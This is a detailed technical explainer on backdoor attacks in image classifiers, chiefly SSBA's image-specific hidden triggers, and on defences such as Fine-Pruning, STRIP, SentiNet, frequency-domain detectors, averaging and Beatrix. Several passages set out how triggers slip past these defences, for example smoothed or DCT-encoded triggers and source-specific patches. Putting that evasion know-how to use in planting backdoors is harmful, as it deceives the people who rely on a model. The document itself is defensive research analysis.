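Some neurons in a trained network hardly respond to clean images. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg suspected that a backdoor uses these neurons. In their 2018 defence, Fine-Pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons of a late layer by how active they are, and switches off the least active ones first. If the backdoor depends on them, switching them off disables it and barely changes accuracy on clean images.

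Li and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18. After they removed 20% of its neurons, the ASR of BadNets and Blended dropped sharply, with Blended's below 10% on both datasets. SSBA's ASR fell by less than five percentage points and stayed above 95%. With VGG-16, Blended's ASR on the ImageNet subset fell below 10% after they removed 60% of the neurons, while SSBA's stayed above 95%.

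The full Fine-Pruning method also fine-tunes the network after pruning, by training it a little further on clean images. Li and colleagues describe only the pruning, so their results concern only that step. Later benchmarks have retested Fine-Pruning on SSBA.

They suggest that a fixed trigger is simple, so the network needs only a few separate neurons to recognise it, whereas varying triggers are more complicated and share neurons with ordinary images. They say this is only probably the reason. Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and whether the backdoor's neurons are inactive could depend as much on the type of signal as on its variation. Neurons that detect fine texture respond to fur, grass and fabric. If the network detects SSBA's noise with the same neurons, pruning will not remove them, and a fixed noise pattern might survive just as well. Few natural images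 have a white square with a cross in the corner, so neurons that detect that trigger are more likely to be inactive on clean images and get pruned.

Even a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch can involve more of a network's neurons than the explanation suggests. Wang, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by how differently they responded to clean and triggered images. In a traffic-sign model with a white-square backdoor, the top 1% of neurons were enough to produce the wrong label, but the researchers had to remove close to 30% to disable the backdoor, because other neurons could produce the wrong label too.

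### STRIP: laying other pictures on top

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each image that a user submits to the model. The defender makes many copies of the image, blends a different clean picture into each, and looks at the predictions. If the submitted image is clean, the predictions should change with the blended picture, whereas a trigger that works on any image should keep producing the target label.

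The measure of disagreement is entropy, which is low when a prediction is certain and high when the probability is spread over many classes. If yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for the nth blended copy, the entropy of that copy is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the score of the submitted image is the average over all N copies:

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

Gao and colleagues usually made 100 copies. To set the threshold, the defender measures H on clean images and accepts that, say, 1% of them will fall below it. On CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger, the lowest H among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001.

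A small example shows why SSBA could escape. Suppose a model has four classes and the defender blends each submitted image with four other pictures, one at a time. If a patch trigger survives the blending, the model might predict the target label with 97% confidence every time and give each other class 1%. If blending stops an SSBA trigger from working, the model might predict a different class each time, with 70% confidence, and give the other three 10% each.

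| Submitted image | Predictions on the four copies | Average of the four entropies | Entropy of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a patch | Always the target label, 97% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SSBA, model unsure | A different class each time, 70% | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| SSBA, model confident | A different class each time, 97% | 0.24 | 2.00 |

In the first two rows, the patch has the lower score by either measure. The third row is more complicated because STRIP's formula averages the entropies of the individual copies, so it measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not how much its predictions disagree. If the model were confident about every copy, STRIP would score scattered predictions like those caused by a patch. Li and colleagues describe the score as the entropy of the average prediction, which would distinguish the two cases. But they say they used STRIP's default settings,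 so it is unclear which version produced their results.

SSBA's images had higher entropy than those of BadNets and Blended, with both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. This makes SSBA harder to catch than a corner patch, but it does not show that SSBA would get past STRIP, which would require entropy about as high as that of clean images. Li and colleagues report entropy scores for the three attacks, but not how many SSBA images would pass a threshold set on clean images.

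Blending could disable an SSBA trigger in two ways. The explanation based on variation is that the encoder computed the residual for the original picture, so the residual no longer matches once blending changes that picture. But blending also weakens the residual and covers it with another picture's texture, which could happen to a fixed noise pattern too. In an equal mix, a typical change of 11 levels shrinks to between 5 and 6, while the white square's change of about 150 levels shrinks to about 75.

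STRIP can catch shared triggers that are large or faint. Gao and colleagues blended the Hello Kitty cartoon into whole CIFAR-10 images at 30% strength, and STRIP separated all the triggered images from the clean ones, though only narrowly. With a patch at 10% strength, it missed 0.1% of triggered images at a threshold set for 0.5% false alarms. Blended's corner square in the SSBA experiments was equally faint, and its entropy was still lower than SSBA's. So neither coverage nor faintness alone seems to explain SSBA's higher entropy. But none of these triggers was faint noise over the whole image, and noise may be easier to drown out than a cartoon or a square with sharp edges.

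Conversely, a trigger that never varies can defeat STRIP. Gao and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 model a backdoor that responded to a fixed patch on images from seven classes but was meant to ignore it on others. They concluded that STRIP is not effective against such source-specific triggers, because blending in a picture from another class can switch the backdoor off. STRIP depends on the trigger having the same effect whatever the picture, but it doesn't need the trigger's pixels to be identical across images.

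### SentiNet: cutting out the suspicious region

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, also check submitted images, but they look for the part of the image that controls the prediction. To find it they use Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the regions that influenced a network's decision. A late layer of an image network outputs a set of coarse grids, A¹, A² and so on, each of which responds to a certain feature at different places in the picture. Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score y of class c would rise on average if the values in grid k increased:

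αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y_c / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Z is the number of positions in the grid. The heatmap is then the weighted sum of all the grids, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The defender cuts out the area where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. Because this area may include the real object as well as a trigger, the defender also makes heatmaps for other plausible classes and subtracts the parts the heatmaps share.

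They then paste the region onto clean pictures and count how many the model reclassifies as the suspicious class. A large region can cause errors just by covering the object, so they repeat the test with random noise in the same shape. If the original region changes most predictions but the model's confidence stays high with the noise, the region is probably a trigger. On a face-recognition model with a square trigger, SentiNet detected 99.2% of the successful attacks. On a traffic-sign model with a flower sticker as the trigger, it detected 85%.

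The method assumes that triggers are localised (confined to a small connected area) and universal (effective on any image). Chou and colleagues state both conditions and exclude changes to the whole image from the attacks they consider. They show that an attacker who can alter every pixel can produce almost any heatmap. SSBA violates both conditions, because its triggers spread across the whole image and each is made for a single image.

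Li and colleagues compared only the heatmaps. Grad-CAM highlighted the corner square in the BadNets and Blended images but found no trigger region in SSBA images, because the residual covers the whole image. They did not paste the highlighted areas onto other pictures, which is the step where a varying trigger should make a difference. A piece cut from an SSBA image would contain both the residual and the content that residual was made for, so it might still activate the backdoor on another picture.

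The closest thing to a control is in an appendix to the SSBA paper, where Li and colleagues adapted two other attacks to ResNet-18 and the ImageNet subset. One used a block that could appear anywhere in the image. The other used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single noise pattern computed to push many different images towards one class. This pattern covers the whole image but is the same in every image. Both attacks had an ASR above 99%. Grad-CAM located the block accurately, and Li and colleagues write that it also "stably identified" the noise pattern.

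This supports their explanation, because a shared trigger that covered the whole image still left a recognisable trace in the heatmaps. The evidence is limited to Grad-CAM and comes from a figure with a few sample images. The noise pattern was also designed to steer a network's predictions, while SSBA's encoder was trained without the classifier, so the two triggers may have differed in strength as well as in how much they varied between images.

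### Spectral Signatures: outliers among the training images

Spectral Signatures, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed in 2018, is meant to find poisoned images in the training data. The defender trains a network on the suspicious data, then takes all images with the same label and extracts their features, the numbers that a late layer computes for each image. If some of the images are poisoned, their features should differ from those of the others in a consistent way.

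To find that difference, the defender subtracts the average from each image's features and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the features vary most. An image's outlier score measures how far its features lie from the average along that direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

Li and colleagues wrote their own version using an existing toolkit, because they found no released code for the original. The default threshold was again meant for CIFAR-10, so they set no threshold and compared the scores of about 100 images, half clean and half poisoned. Many clean images had unexpectedly large scores, so they concluded that SSBA defeats the method.

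The test may be weak evidence about SSBA, because the detection method needs poisoned images to be a minority. Suppose the clean and poisoned images under one label form two tight groups, separated along the main direction. The average lies closer to the larger group, so the images in the smaller group get higher scores.

| Share of images that are poisoned | Distance of clean images from the average | Distance of poisoned images from the average |
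|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 D | 0.95 D |
| 50% | 0.50 D | 0.50 D |
| 96% | 0.96 D | 0.04 D |

Li and colleagues do not say which images they used to calculate the average and the main direction. In the main ImageNet experiment, about 96% of the training images with the target label were poisoned. If they used those images, clean images would have had higher scores than poisoned ones under any attack that separates the two groups well, including the white square. If they used the 100 test images, half of them poisoned, the two groups would have had roughly equal scores. They also report no scores for BadNets or Blended, which would have revealed such a problem. This result is the weakest of the six as evidence that varying triggers defeat a defence.

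### Testing the explanation

Li and colleagues' face experiments test the shared-trigger explanation. If SSBA evades detection because each residual works only on its own image, it should lose most of its advantage on the faces, where 98.1% of residuals from other images still worked. The high Neural Cleanse index with VGG-16 fits this prediction. But STRIP's entropy was higher for SSBA than for the corner patches on the faces too, and pruning hardly affected SSBA on either dataset. Something besides the mismatch between residuals and images must have contributed, and the obvious candidate is the noise-like, spread-out signal.

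A different attack provides better evidence for the explanation. Ma and colleagues, whose own detector does catch SSBA, tested three of the six defences on fixed triggers and on the input-aware dynamic attack, which trains the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of backdoors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%.

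| Defence | Traffic signs: fixed triggers | Traffic signs: input-aware | CIFAR-10: fixed triggers | CIFAR-10: input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75.4% | 12.4% | 66.7% | 30.8% |
| STRIP | 91.9% | 29.7% | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SentiNet | 93.8% | 0% | 93.5% | 0% |

All three defences did much worse against the input-aware attack. Its patterns are plainly visible, so faintness cannot be the reason. The best explanation for STRIP's failure is that each trigger is tied to its image. The trigger's size is an unlikely reason, since STRIP had detected the cartoon that filled the whole image. For SentiNet and Neural Cleanse, the reason is still unclear, because the input-aware patterns are scattered over separate parts of the image and both defences search for something small or compact.

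A full control for SSBA would separate variation from coverage by testing all four combinations:

| Area covered | Same trigger on every image | Different trigger on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Corner only | BadNets and Blended, against four defences | Not tested in the 2021 paper |
| Whole image | A universal noise pattern, with Grad-CAM only | SSBA, against all six defences |

The most useful addition would be to run the six defences on classifiers that, like those of Zhu and colleagues, were trained with a fixed SSBA residual. This residual would cover the same area as SSBA's triggers and be the same kind of noise. If it also stood out no more than they do, any remaining difference in the results would be due to the triggers varying from image to image. For the fourth combination, a researcher could keep only the corner of each SSBA residual, if a classifier can still learn from so little.

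None of the tests described here provides that full control. Zhu and colleagues used their classifiers to compare attack success rates, and running the six defences on them too would take little extra work. If the defences caught the fixed residuals and missed SSBA, Li and colleagues would be right about the cause. If they missed both, defenders would have to worry about any faint noise that covers the whole image, even when it is the same in every image.

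## Looking for traces of the residual in the image itself

SSBA's residual changes a typical pixel value by about 11 levels out of 255, so software might find it even when people miss it. A detector that worked on the image alone would not need the suspect model, so a defender could screen a dataset before training on it. It also wouldn't matter much if the trigger varied between images. But the defender has no clean originals to subtract, so the detector must find something in the image that ordinary photographs lack.

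### Photographs as sums of waves

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and faint noise disturbs this regularity. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, makes the disturbance easy to measure. It rewrites an image of N × N pixels as a sum of wave patterns:

D(k, l) = w_k w_l Σ_x Σ_y g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k / N] cos[π(y + ½)l / N]

Here g(x, y) is the value of the pixel at position (x, y), and D(k, l) is the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency k and vertical frequency l. The constants w_k and w_l only set the scale. D(0, 0) reflects the overall brightness, low frequencies describe broad areas, and high frequencies describe fine detail.

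A row of four pixels is enough to show the effect. In the second line of the table, the values alternately rise and fall by 5.

| Pixel values | Frequency 0 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 102, 104, 106 | 206 | −4.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 105, 97, 109, 101 | 206 | −0.6 | 0 | 8.9 |

The change is about 5% of each pixel value, but it makes the highest-frequency wave almost thirty times as strong. In natural photographs, the strength of the waves is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their frequency. There is therefore almost no signal at high frequencies, so an addition there stands out.

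### A detector trained without real triggers

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, examined eight older triggers in this way, including the white square, the Hello Kitty overlay and two kinds of faint noise. All of them added strong high frequencies to the image. A patch adds them because it has sharp edges, and an overlay adds them because mixing two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

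One detector is a small network trained to separate the DCTs of clean training images from those of altered copies, one copy per image. Each copy was altered with a white or coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow, or a faint second picture. Training used no real triggers or backdoored models.

Zeng and colleagues' detector, trained on the DCT of each image, caught 98.5% of triggered images on average over CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces. Judging by the published accuracies, it also flagged about 2% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 1% on the faces and 12% on the traffic signs. When they trained a detector on the pixels instead, it caught only 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 images with a white-square trigger. The DCT is reversible, so it adds no information, but it evidently makes the information easier for a network to learn.

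The detector still needs clean images similar to those it will check. One trained on CIFAR-10 caught at least 96% of the traffic signs carrying each type of trigger, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Briefly retraining it with 100 clean signs cut false alarms to about 17% in most tests. But it then caught only 46% of the signs with the Hello Kitty trigger, down from 96%.

### Whether SSBA's encoder should leave high frequencies

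These tests did not include SSBA, but one of the explanations might apply to it. Networks that generate images start from small grids of numbers and enlarge them, a step called upsampling. Suppose a network doubles the row 10, 20, 30 by repeating each value, which gives 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30. The differences between neighbours now alternate between 0 and 10, a regular pattern that a smooth gradient in a photograph would not have. Later layers can smooth this pattern, but some of it tends to remain. Earlier research on computer-generated faces had found such high-frequency artefacts.

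SSBA adopted StegaStamp's encoder, which upsamples the grids that carry the message and then upsamples its grids four more times inside the U-Net. The residual could therefore contain upsampling patterns that the original photograph lacks.

StegaStamp's training, by contrast, discourages the encoder from putting its message in the highest frequencies, because the decoder had to read images after a blur with a standard deviation of at least one pixel. Even the weakest of these blurs leaves less than 1% of a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel, but about 73% of one that repeats every eight pixels. It is unclear whether Li and colleagues used these distortions for SSBA, so we can't tell from theory alone how detectable its residuals are.

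### Three tests that disagree

Three teams later ran the frequency detector on SSBA to compare it with their own detectors: Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*; Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) in *SCALE-UP*; and Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) in *BaDExpert*. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

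| Test | Dataset | SSBA | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.989 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.889 | 0.979 |
| Liu and colleagues | Traffic signs | 0.544 | 0.981 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet subset, 200 classes | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.497 | 0.891 |
| Guo and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 0.540 | 0.864 |
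| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.751 | 0.751 |

The CIFAR-10 results for SSBA range from useless to good. The result of Xie and colleagues is the easiest to explain, because half of their test images had extra random noise. Training had taught the detector to treat noise as a sign of tampering, so it would flag noisy images whether or not they contained a trigger. Suppose it separates the original images perfectly but gives every noisy image the same score as a triggered one. Half of the clean images then rank below all the triggered ones, and the other half tie with them. Since the AUC counts a tie as half right, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In their test, the detector's AUC was between 0.749 and 0.751 for seven of the twelve attacks.

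Their other measurement, on images without the noise, supports this reading. When they rejected every image the detector flagged, SSBA's attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 93.9% to 90.8%. The detector caught practically all SSBA images, with about 3% false alarms.

Guo and colleagues also added noisy copies to their test sets, but the noise alone cannot explain an AUC of 0.497. A triggered image can be paired with a clean one in four equally common ways, since each can be noisy or not. A detector that separates the original images perfectly ranks every pair of originals correctly. If noise makes all images look alike, it ranks half of the noisy pairs correctly. The noisy images must score above the clean originals or below the triggered originals, so the detector also ranks at least one of the two kinds of mixed pair correctly. The lowest possible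 AUC is then (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.625, so their detector cannot have separated the original images perfectly.

The cause may be the SSBA images. Liu and colleagues followed the settings of one public collection of attack code, while Guo and colleagues used another. Two separately trained encoders can leave traces of different strength. The teams may also have trained the detector differently. Running each team's detector on both sets of images would show which explanation is right.

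The results on the ImageNet subset reverse those of 2021. The detector found nearly all the SSBA images but could hardly tell BadNets images from clean ones. BadNets adds a small square, which has little effect on the spectrum of a large picture, whereas SSBA's residual covers the whole picture. The failure on traffic signs is harder to explain, since the same detector found BadNets and Blended images there with an AUC of at least 0.98.

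### Triggers designed for the frequency domain

Attackers can also avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues first removed them from simple patches and pictures, which lowered the average attack success rate to 75.5%. They then searched for a trigger that was smooth from the start, and on CIFAR-10 it reached a success rate of 97.3% with 10% of the training data poisoned. After they retrained their detector on this trigger, it classified 82.5% of images correctly and caught 89.4% of the other smoothed triggers, which it had not been trained on. Retraining it on an ordinary smoothed pattern helped only against that pattern.

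Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, went further and wrote the trigger directly into the DCT coefficients. Their attack, FTrojan, divides an image into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and strengthens one medium and one high frequency in each block's colour information, to which people are less sensitive than to brightness. The average attack success rate was 98.8%. Wang and colleagues report that FTrojan evaded or weakened the defences they tried, including some they had designed for the frequency domain.

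Both triggers are the same on every image, so a defender who collected enough poisoned images might find them by averaging. This should be much harder with SSBA.

### Averaging many images

Suppose the residual of image i consists of a common part c and a part vᵢ that varies from image to image and is zero on average. The average of n residuals is

(1/n) Σ rᵢ = c + (1/n) Σ vᵢ

If the varying parts are independent and have standard deviation σ, the last term is typically about σ/√n. Using four times as many images halves this error but leaves the common part unchanged.

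If c is 2 levels at one pixel value and the whole residual is typically 11, as in SSBA, the varying part has a standard deviation of about 10.8. A defender without the originals has to subtract the average of other clean photographs, and content varies far more between photographs than the residuals do. If the content varies by 60 levels, the errors are as follows.

| Number of images averaged | Error with the originals | Error with other clean images |
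|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A few hundred images are enough to reveal a common part of 2 levels if the originals are available. Without the originals, a common part of that size is only about twice the error even after 10,000 images, the total number that Li and colleagues poisoned in their main ImageNet experiment. Combining many pixels would help if the pattern repeated across the picture.

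The defender also has to know which images to average. If 1% of the images in a dataset were poisoned, averaging the whole dataset would shrink the common part from 2 levels to 0.02. Averaging each class separately works better, because an attack that mislabels its poisoned images concentrates them in one class. But the class averages would still differ in subject matter, however many images the defender used, since goldfish pictures, for example, are on average more orange than other pictures.

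### What averaging found in watermarks

Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, tried averaging on ten image watermarks, which hide a message or mark of ownership in a picture. They averaged up to 5,000 watermarked images, subtracted the average of clean ones, and removed the resulting pattern from other watermarked images. For the clean images, they used the matching originals in some tests and unrelated photographs in others.

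It broke five content-agnostic methods, which add much the same pattern to every picture. For DwtDctSvd, which uses fixed mathematical transforms, the decoder then read only 57% of the bits correctly. For RoSteALS it read 24%, worse than guessing, presumably because the subtraction went too far and reversed many of the bits. RoSteALS computes its pattern with a neural network, but the network does not take the picture into account, so using a neural encoder is not enough to protect a method from this subtraction.

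The decoders of the content-adaptive methods, which fit the mark to the picture, still worked more than 95% of the time. For HiDDeN, another encoder-decoder system, the average residual shrank to zero. Yang and colleagues also class StegaStamp as content-adaptive, but they did not include it in the ten methods they tested. Their classification suggests that SSBA would also survive, but it doesn't show how much of SSBA's residual is common to all images.

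A method can also survive removal and still leave a trace. The average for Stable Signature, one of the methods that survived, showed a repeating grid, and the average for RivaGAN had a greenish tint. Subtracting these patterns did not stop the decoders from working, but the patterns might help a defender who only wants to know whether someone has altered a set of pictures.

Conversely, the images can share a rule even when their residuals average to zero. In the earlier example of the four even pixels, the attacker always subtracts 1 from odd values, so the average residual at those pixels is about −0.5, and averaging finds them. If the attacker added or subtracted 1 at random, the average would be zero, and averaging would miss the rule.

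SSBA makes averaging easier in one respect, because every poisoned image contains the same string. Removing the Tree-Ring watermark worked much less well when Yang and colleagues mixed images with three different marks, and its detection score after removal rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7. Averaging seems most promising on SSBA's face dataset, where 98.1% of residuals still worked on other people's pictures. If the residuals are interchangeable because they are alike, their average should be well above zero. Li and colleagues had the originals and could have checked this by averaging their roughly 3,000 poisoned faces.

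### When the defender has the encoder

A defender with the attacker's encoder could make as many encoded images as needed and train an ordinary classifier to tell them from clean ones. StegaStamp includes two networks that do something similar. One is the critic used during training. The other is a detector that Tancik and colleagues trained for use with a phone camera, which marks the areas of a larger photograph that seem to contain an encoded picture.

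Neither network proves that detection would be accurate. Training against the critic pushes the encoder to remove whatever the critic detects, and Tancik and colleagues do not report how often the critic was right at the end. They trained the detector on encoded pictures pasted into other photographs, so it may partly have learned to recognise the edges of a pasted picture. The detector also missed the encoded picture in some video frames. But the encoder cannot remove every trace, because the decoder has to be able to read the message.

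A defender could also use the decoder to read the bits in every training image. If thousands of images with the same label gave nearly the same string, the defender would have found the attack. The 40 check bits, which are of no use to the attacker, would help, since a clean image would rarely produce bits that pass the check. The defender would need the decoder that was trained with the attacker's encoder, because another pair of networks, trained from a different random start, may hide its bits differently.

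### When the encoder is unknown

An attacker is unlikely to publish the encoder. *SteganoGAN* (2019), which presents a steganography system, tests whether a defender who has the software but not the attacker's trained network could detect the images. The researchers trained several versions of their encoder and set aside the images from one. They then trained a detector on images from one of the other versions, then two, and so on. The paper concludes that detecting the images would be difficult without the exact model parameters.

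SSBA may be easier to detect than that result suggests. The detector in *SteganoGAN* did better when the images contained more hidden bits per pixel. SSBA hides only 100 bits in 50,176 pixels, but its residual is large for so short a message, and a detector reacts to changes in the image regardless of the message's length. A direct test would train a detector on images from one SSBA encoder and try it on images from another. Li and colleagues had the images for this, since they poisoned each dataset with both of their encoders.

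Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding needles in a haystack*, avoid the problem by learning from the suspicious images themselves. Their method, WMD, needs a set of clean reference images but no encoder. It trains a small network to give low scores to the reference images and high scores to everything in the suspicious set. These aims largely cancel out for the clean images in the suspicious set, because they look like the reference images. Encoded images contain something extra, which the network can use to raise only their scores.

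In practice, the two aims don't cancel out perfectly, and clean images greatly outnumber encoded ones. WMD therefore penalises high scores on reference images steeply and pushes the scores of all suspicious images up equally. At regular intervals, it also discards the lowest-scoring suspicious images and restarts the network, so that encoded images make up a growing share of those that remain.

With 10% of the images poisoned, WMD detected SSBA with an AUC of 0.987. At a threshold that caught 90% of the poisoned images, it flagged 1% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 images, 1,000 of them poisoned, it would flag 900 poisoned and 90 clean images, so ten out of eleven flagged images would be poisoned. In the earlier example with human viewers, at the same poisoning rate, about one in six flagged images was poisoned.

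StegaStamp's own images were harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.94 on three datasets. Only 5% of the images in that test were encoded, each with 64 bits. Some of the more detailed figures are inconsistent. On ImageNet, WMD reportedly caught 90% of the StegaStamp images with 8.2% false alarms, but only 81.9% when Pan and colleagues allowed 10%. Allowing more false alarms should not lower the detection rate, unless the figures are averages over runs that differed a lot.

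The share of encoded images probably affects how easily they can be detected. When StegaStamp images made up only 1.25% of the ImageNet set, alongside three other watermarks, the AUC fell from 0.912 to 0.802. Pan and colleagues report SSBA only at 10%, so we don't know how detectable it is at 2%, where the attack still works. An attacker can't go much below 2% to escape detection, since SSBA hardly worked when Zhu and colleagues poisoned only a few hundred images.

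WMD also needs a good reference set, as Pan and colleagues showed with the DwtDctSvd watermark. For watermarked ImageNet photographs, the AUC was 0.968 with other ImageNet photographs as the reference and 0.957 with COCO photographs, but 0.612 with celebrity faces. The network had presumably learned to tell faces from other subjects. Replacing up to 40% of the reference images with computer-generated ones did little harm if the generator worked from captions of the suspicious images, but at 60% the AUC fell to 0.784.

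Even a perfect detector of encoded images would flag some harmless ones, because many images contain invisible watermarks for legitimate reasons. Pan and colleagues estimate that about 5% of new images are computer-generated and may be watermarked. Labels help to distinguish these images from backdoored ones. Watermarked images should be spread over many classes and mostly have correct labels, whereas SSBA's encoded images all have the target label, which is wrong for most of them.

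## Detecting poisoned inputs by how the model responds to them

A detector that looks only at the image can mistake a harmless watermark for an SSBA residual. Several detectors therefore also examine how the suspect model responds to the image. A trigger makes a backdoored classifier label a photograph of a dog "goldfish", which an ordinary watermark should not do.

The residuals may differ from image to image, but each one must push the prediction to the target label for the attack to work, and these detectors look for signs of that push. When a triggered picture of a dog is classified as "goldfish", the network probably still computes many dog features, along with whatever pushes it towards "goldfish". A real goldfish gets the same label through different intermediate features. This difference can follow a regular pattern across triggered images even if no two residuals are alike, though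 the pattern may be hard to find.

### Beatrix: channels that respond together

Ma and colleagues designed their detector, Beatrix, to look for the mark inside the network. A layer of an image network outputs n channels, each of which is a grid of m responses to a certain feature. If each channel is one row of a matrix v, the Gram matrix of the layer is

G = vvᵀ

Beatrix computes the entry G₁₂ by multiplying the responses of channels 1 and 2 at each position and adding up the products. The entry is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places. Each diagonal entry, such as G₁₁, describes a single channel.

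Suppose a layer has two channels with four positions each, and the model labels both of these images "goldfish".

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Mean of each channel | G₁₁ | G₂₂ | G₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real goldfish | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Triggered dog | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A detector that compared only the mean responses could not tell the two images apart. Their Gram matrices differ because the channels respond together for the goldfish and separately for the dog.

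The same holds for whole groups of images. If a feature vector x has mean u and covariance matrix S, the average of its Gram matrix xxᵀ is uuᵀ + S. Two groups with the same mean therefore have different average Gram matrices if their covariances differ. SCAn, an earlier detector, tests for a difference in means and assumes that clean and triggered features have the same covariance, so it can miss groups that differ only in covariance.

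Beatrix also computes higher orders of the matrix:

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

It raises every response to the power p before multiplying, and takes the pth root of each sum. This gives strong responses more weight. For example, channels with responses 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 0, 0, 0 both have a diagonal entry of 4 at the first order, but at the second order the entries are √4 = 2 and √16 = 4. Ma and colleagues found that the false positive rate stopped improving after the fourth order, so they used four orders in most of their tests.

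### From the Gram matrix to an alarm

Since G is symmetric, it has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. For a layer with 512 channels, that is 131,328 entries at each order. A defender with 30 clean images per class has far too few to estimate how all the entries vary together, so Beatrix treats each entry separately.

For each entry, the defender takes the clean images of a class and calculates the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the measure that Neural Cleanse also uses. The allowed range runs from 10 MADs below the median to 10 MADs above it. When the model assigns a new image to that class, an entry s within the range has a deviation of zero. Outside the range, the deviation is

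(min − s) / min if s is too low, or (s − max) / max if s is too high

and the image's score is the average over all entries. In the example, suppose the clean goldfish images have a median of 8 and a MAD of 0.2 for G₁₂. The allowed range is then 6 to 10, and the triggered dog's value of 0 has a deviation of (6 − 0) / 6 = 1. If its other two entries are within their ranges, its score is 1/3.

To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly holds back some of the clean images and scores them against the rest. A threshold higher than 95% of these scores should flag about 5% of clean images.

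A defender who has collected many classified images can also look for the target label. In a clean class, the images that Beatrix flags are false alarms and should resemble the others. In the target class, they should form a separate group. Beatrix therefore splits the images of each class into a flagged group P and an unflagged group Q, and compares them with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

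MMD² = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

The similarity of two images depends on the distance between their features, and equals 1 if the features are identical. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.0. If the average between the groups is also 0.8, the result is zero. Beatrix uses a variant with two penalty terms, which works better for small groups of unequal size. It then calculates an anomaly index, as Neural Cleanse does, and flags any class with an index of at least e², or about 7.4.

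Using medians makes the method much better at finding target classes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the median absolute deviation with the ordinary variance, the F1 score for this task on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 62.5%.

### Beatrix on the input-aware attack and on SSBA

The abstract of the Beatrix paper reports an F1 score of 91.1% on "dynamic backdoors", against 36.9% for the state of the art. Both scores are for finding the target class in traffic-sign models backdoored with the input-aware dynamic attack, not SSBA. Beatrix found 41 of the 43 target classes and wrongly flagged six of the 1,806 clean classes.

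SCAn had an F1 score of 36.9%, the best among the rival methods that identify classes. MNTD scored 69.4%, but it only detects whether a whole model contains a backdoor, which is an easier task to score well on. Half of the models in its test had a backdoor, so flipping a coin would score about 50%, compared with about 4% for flipping a coin for each traffic-sign class.

In separate tests of SSBA, Ma and colleagues first examined the backdoored ImageNet model that Li and colleagues had released. Its target class, goldfish, had a much higher anomaly index than the other 199 classes. They then trained 20 SSBA models with different target labels and checked 2,000 individual images, half of them triggered. In the table, recall is the share of target classes or triggered images that the detector found, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

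| Task | Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target class | Neural Cleanse | 35.0% | 15.9% | 21.9% |
| Find the target class | Activation Clustering | 90.0% | 35.3% | 50.7% |
| Find the target class | SCAn | 40.0% | 72.7% | 51.6% |
| Find the target class | Beatrix | 85.0% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Find triggered images | STRIP | 17.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Find triggered images | SentiNet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
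| Find triggered images | SCAn | 45.8% | 79.2% | 58.0% |
| Find triggered images | Beatrix | 98.5% | 99.0% | 98.7% |

Beatrix identified 17 of the 20 target classes and raised no false alarms. Activation Clustering, which splits the features of each class into two groups and checks how cleanly they separate, found 18, but almost two thirds of its alarms were false. SSBA's features evidently do form groups that a simple method can often find, but clean classes can form groups too.

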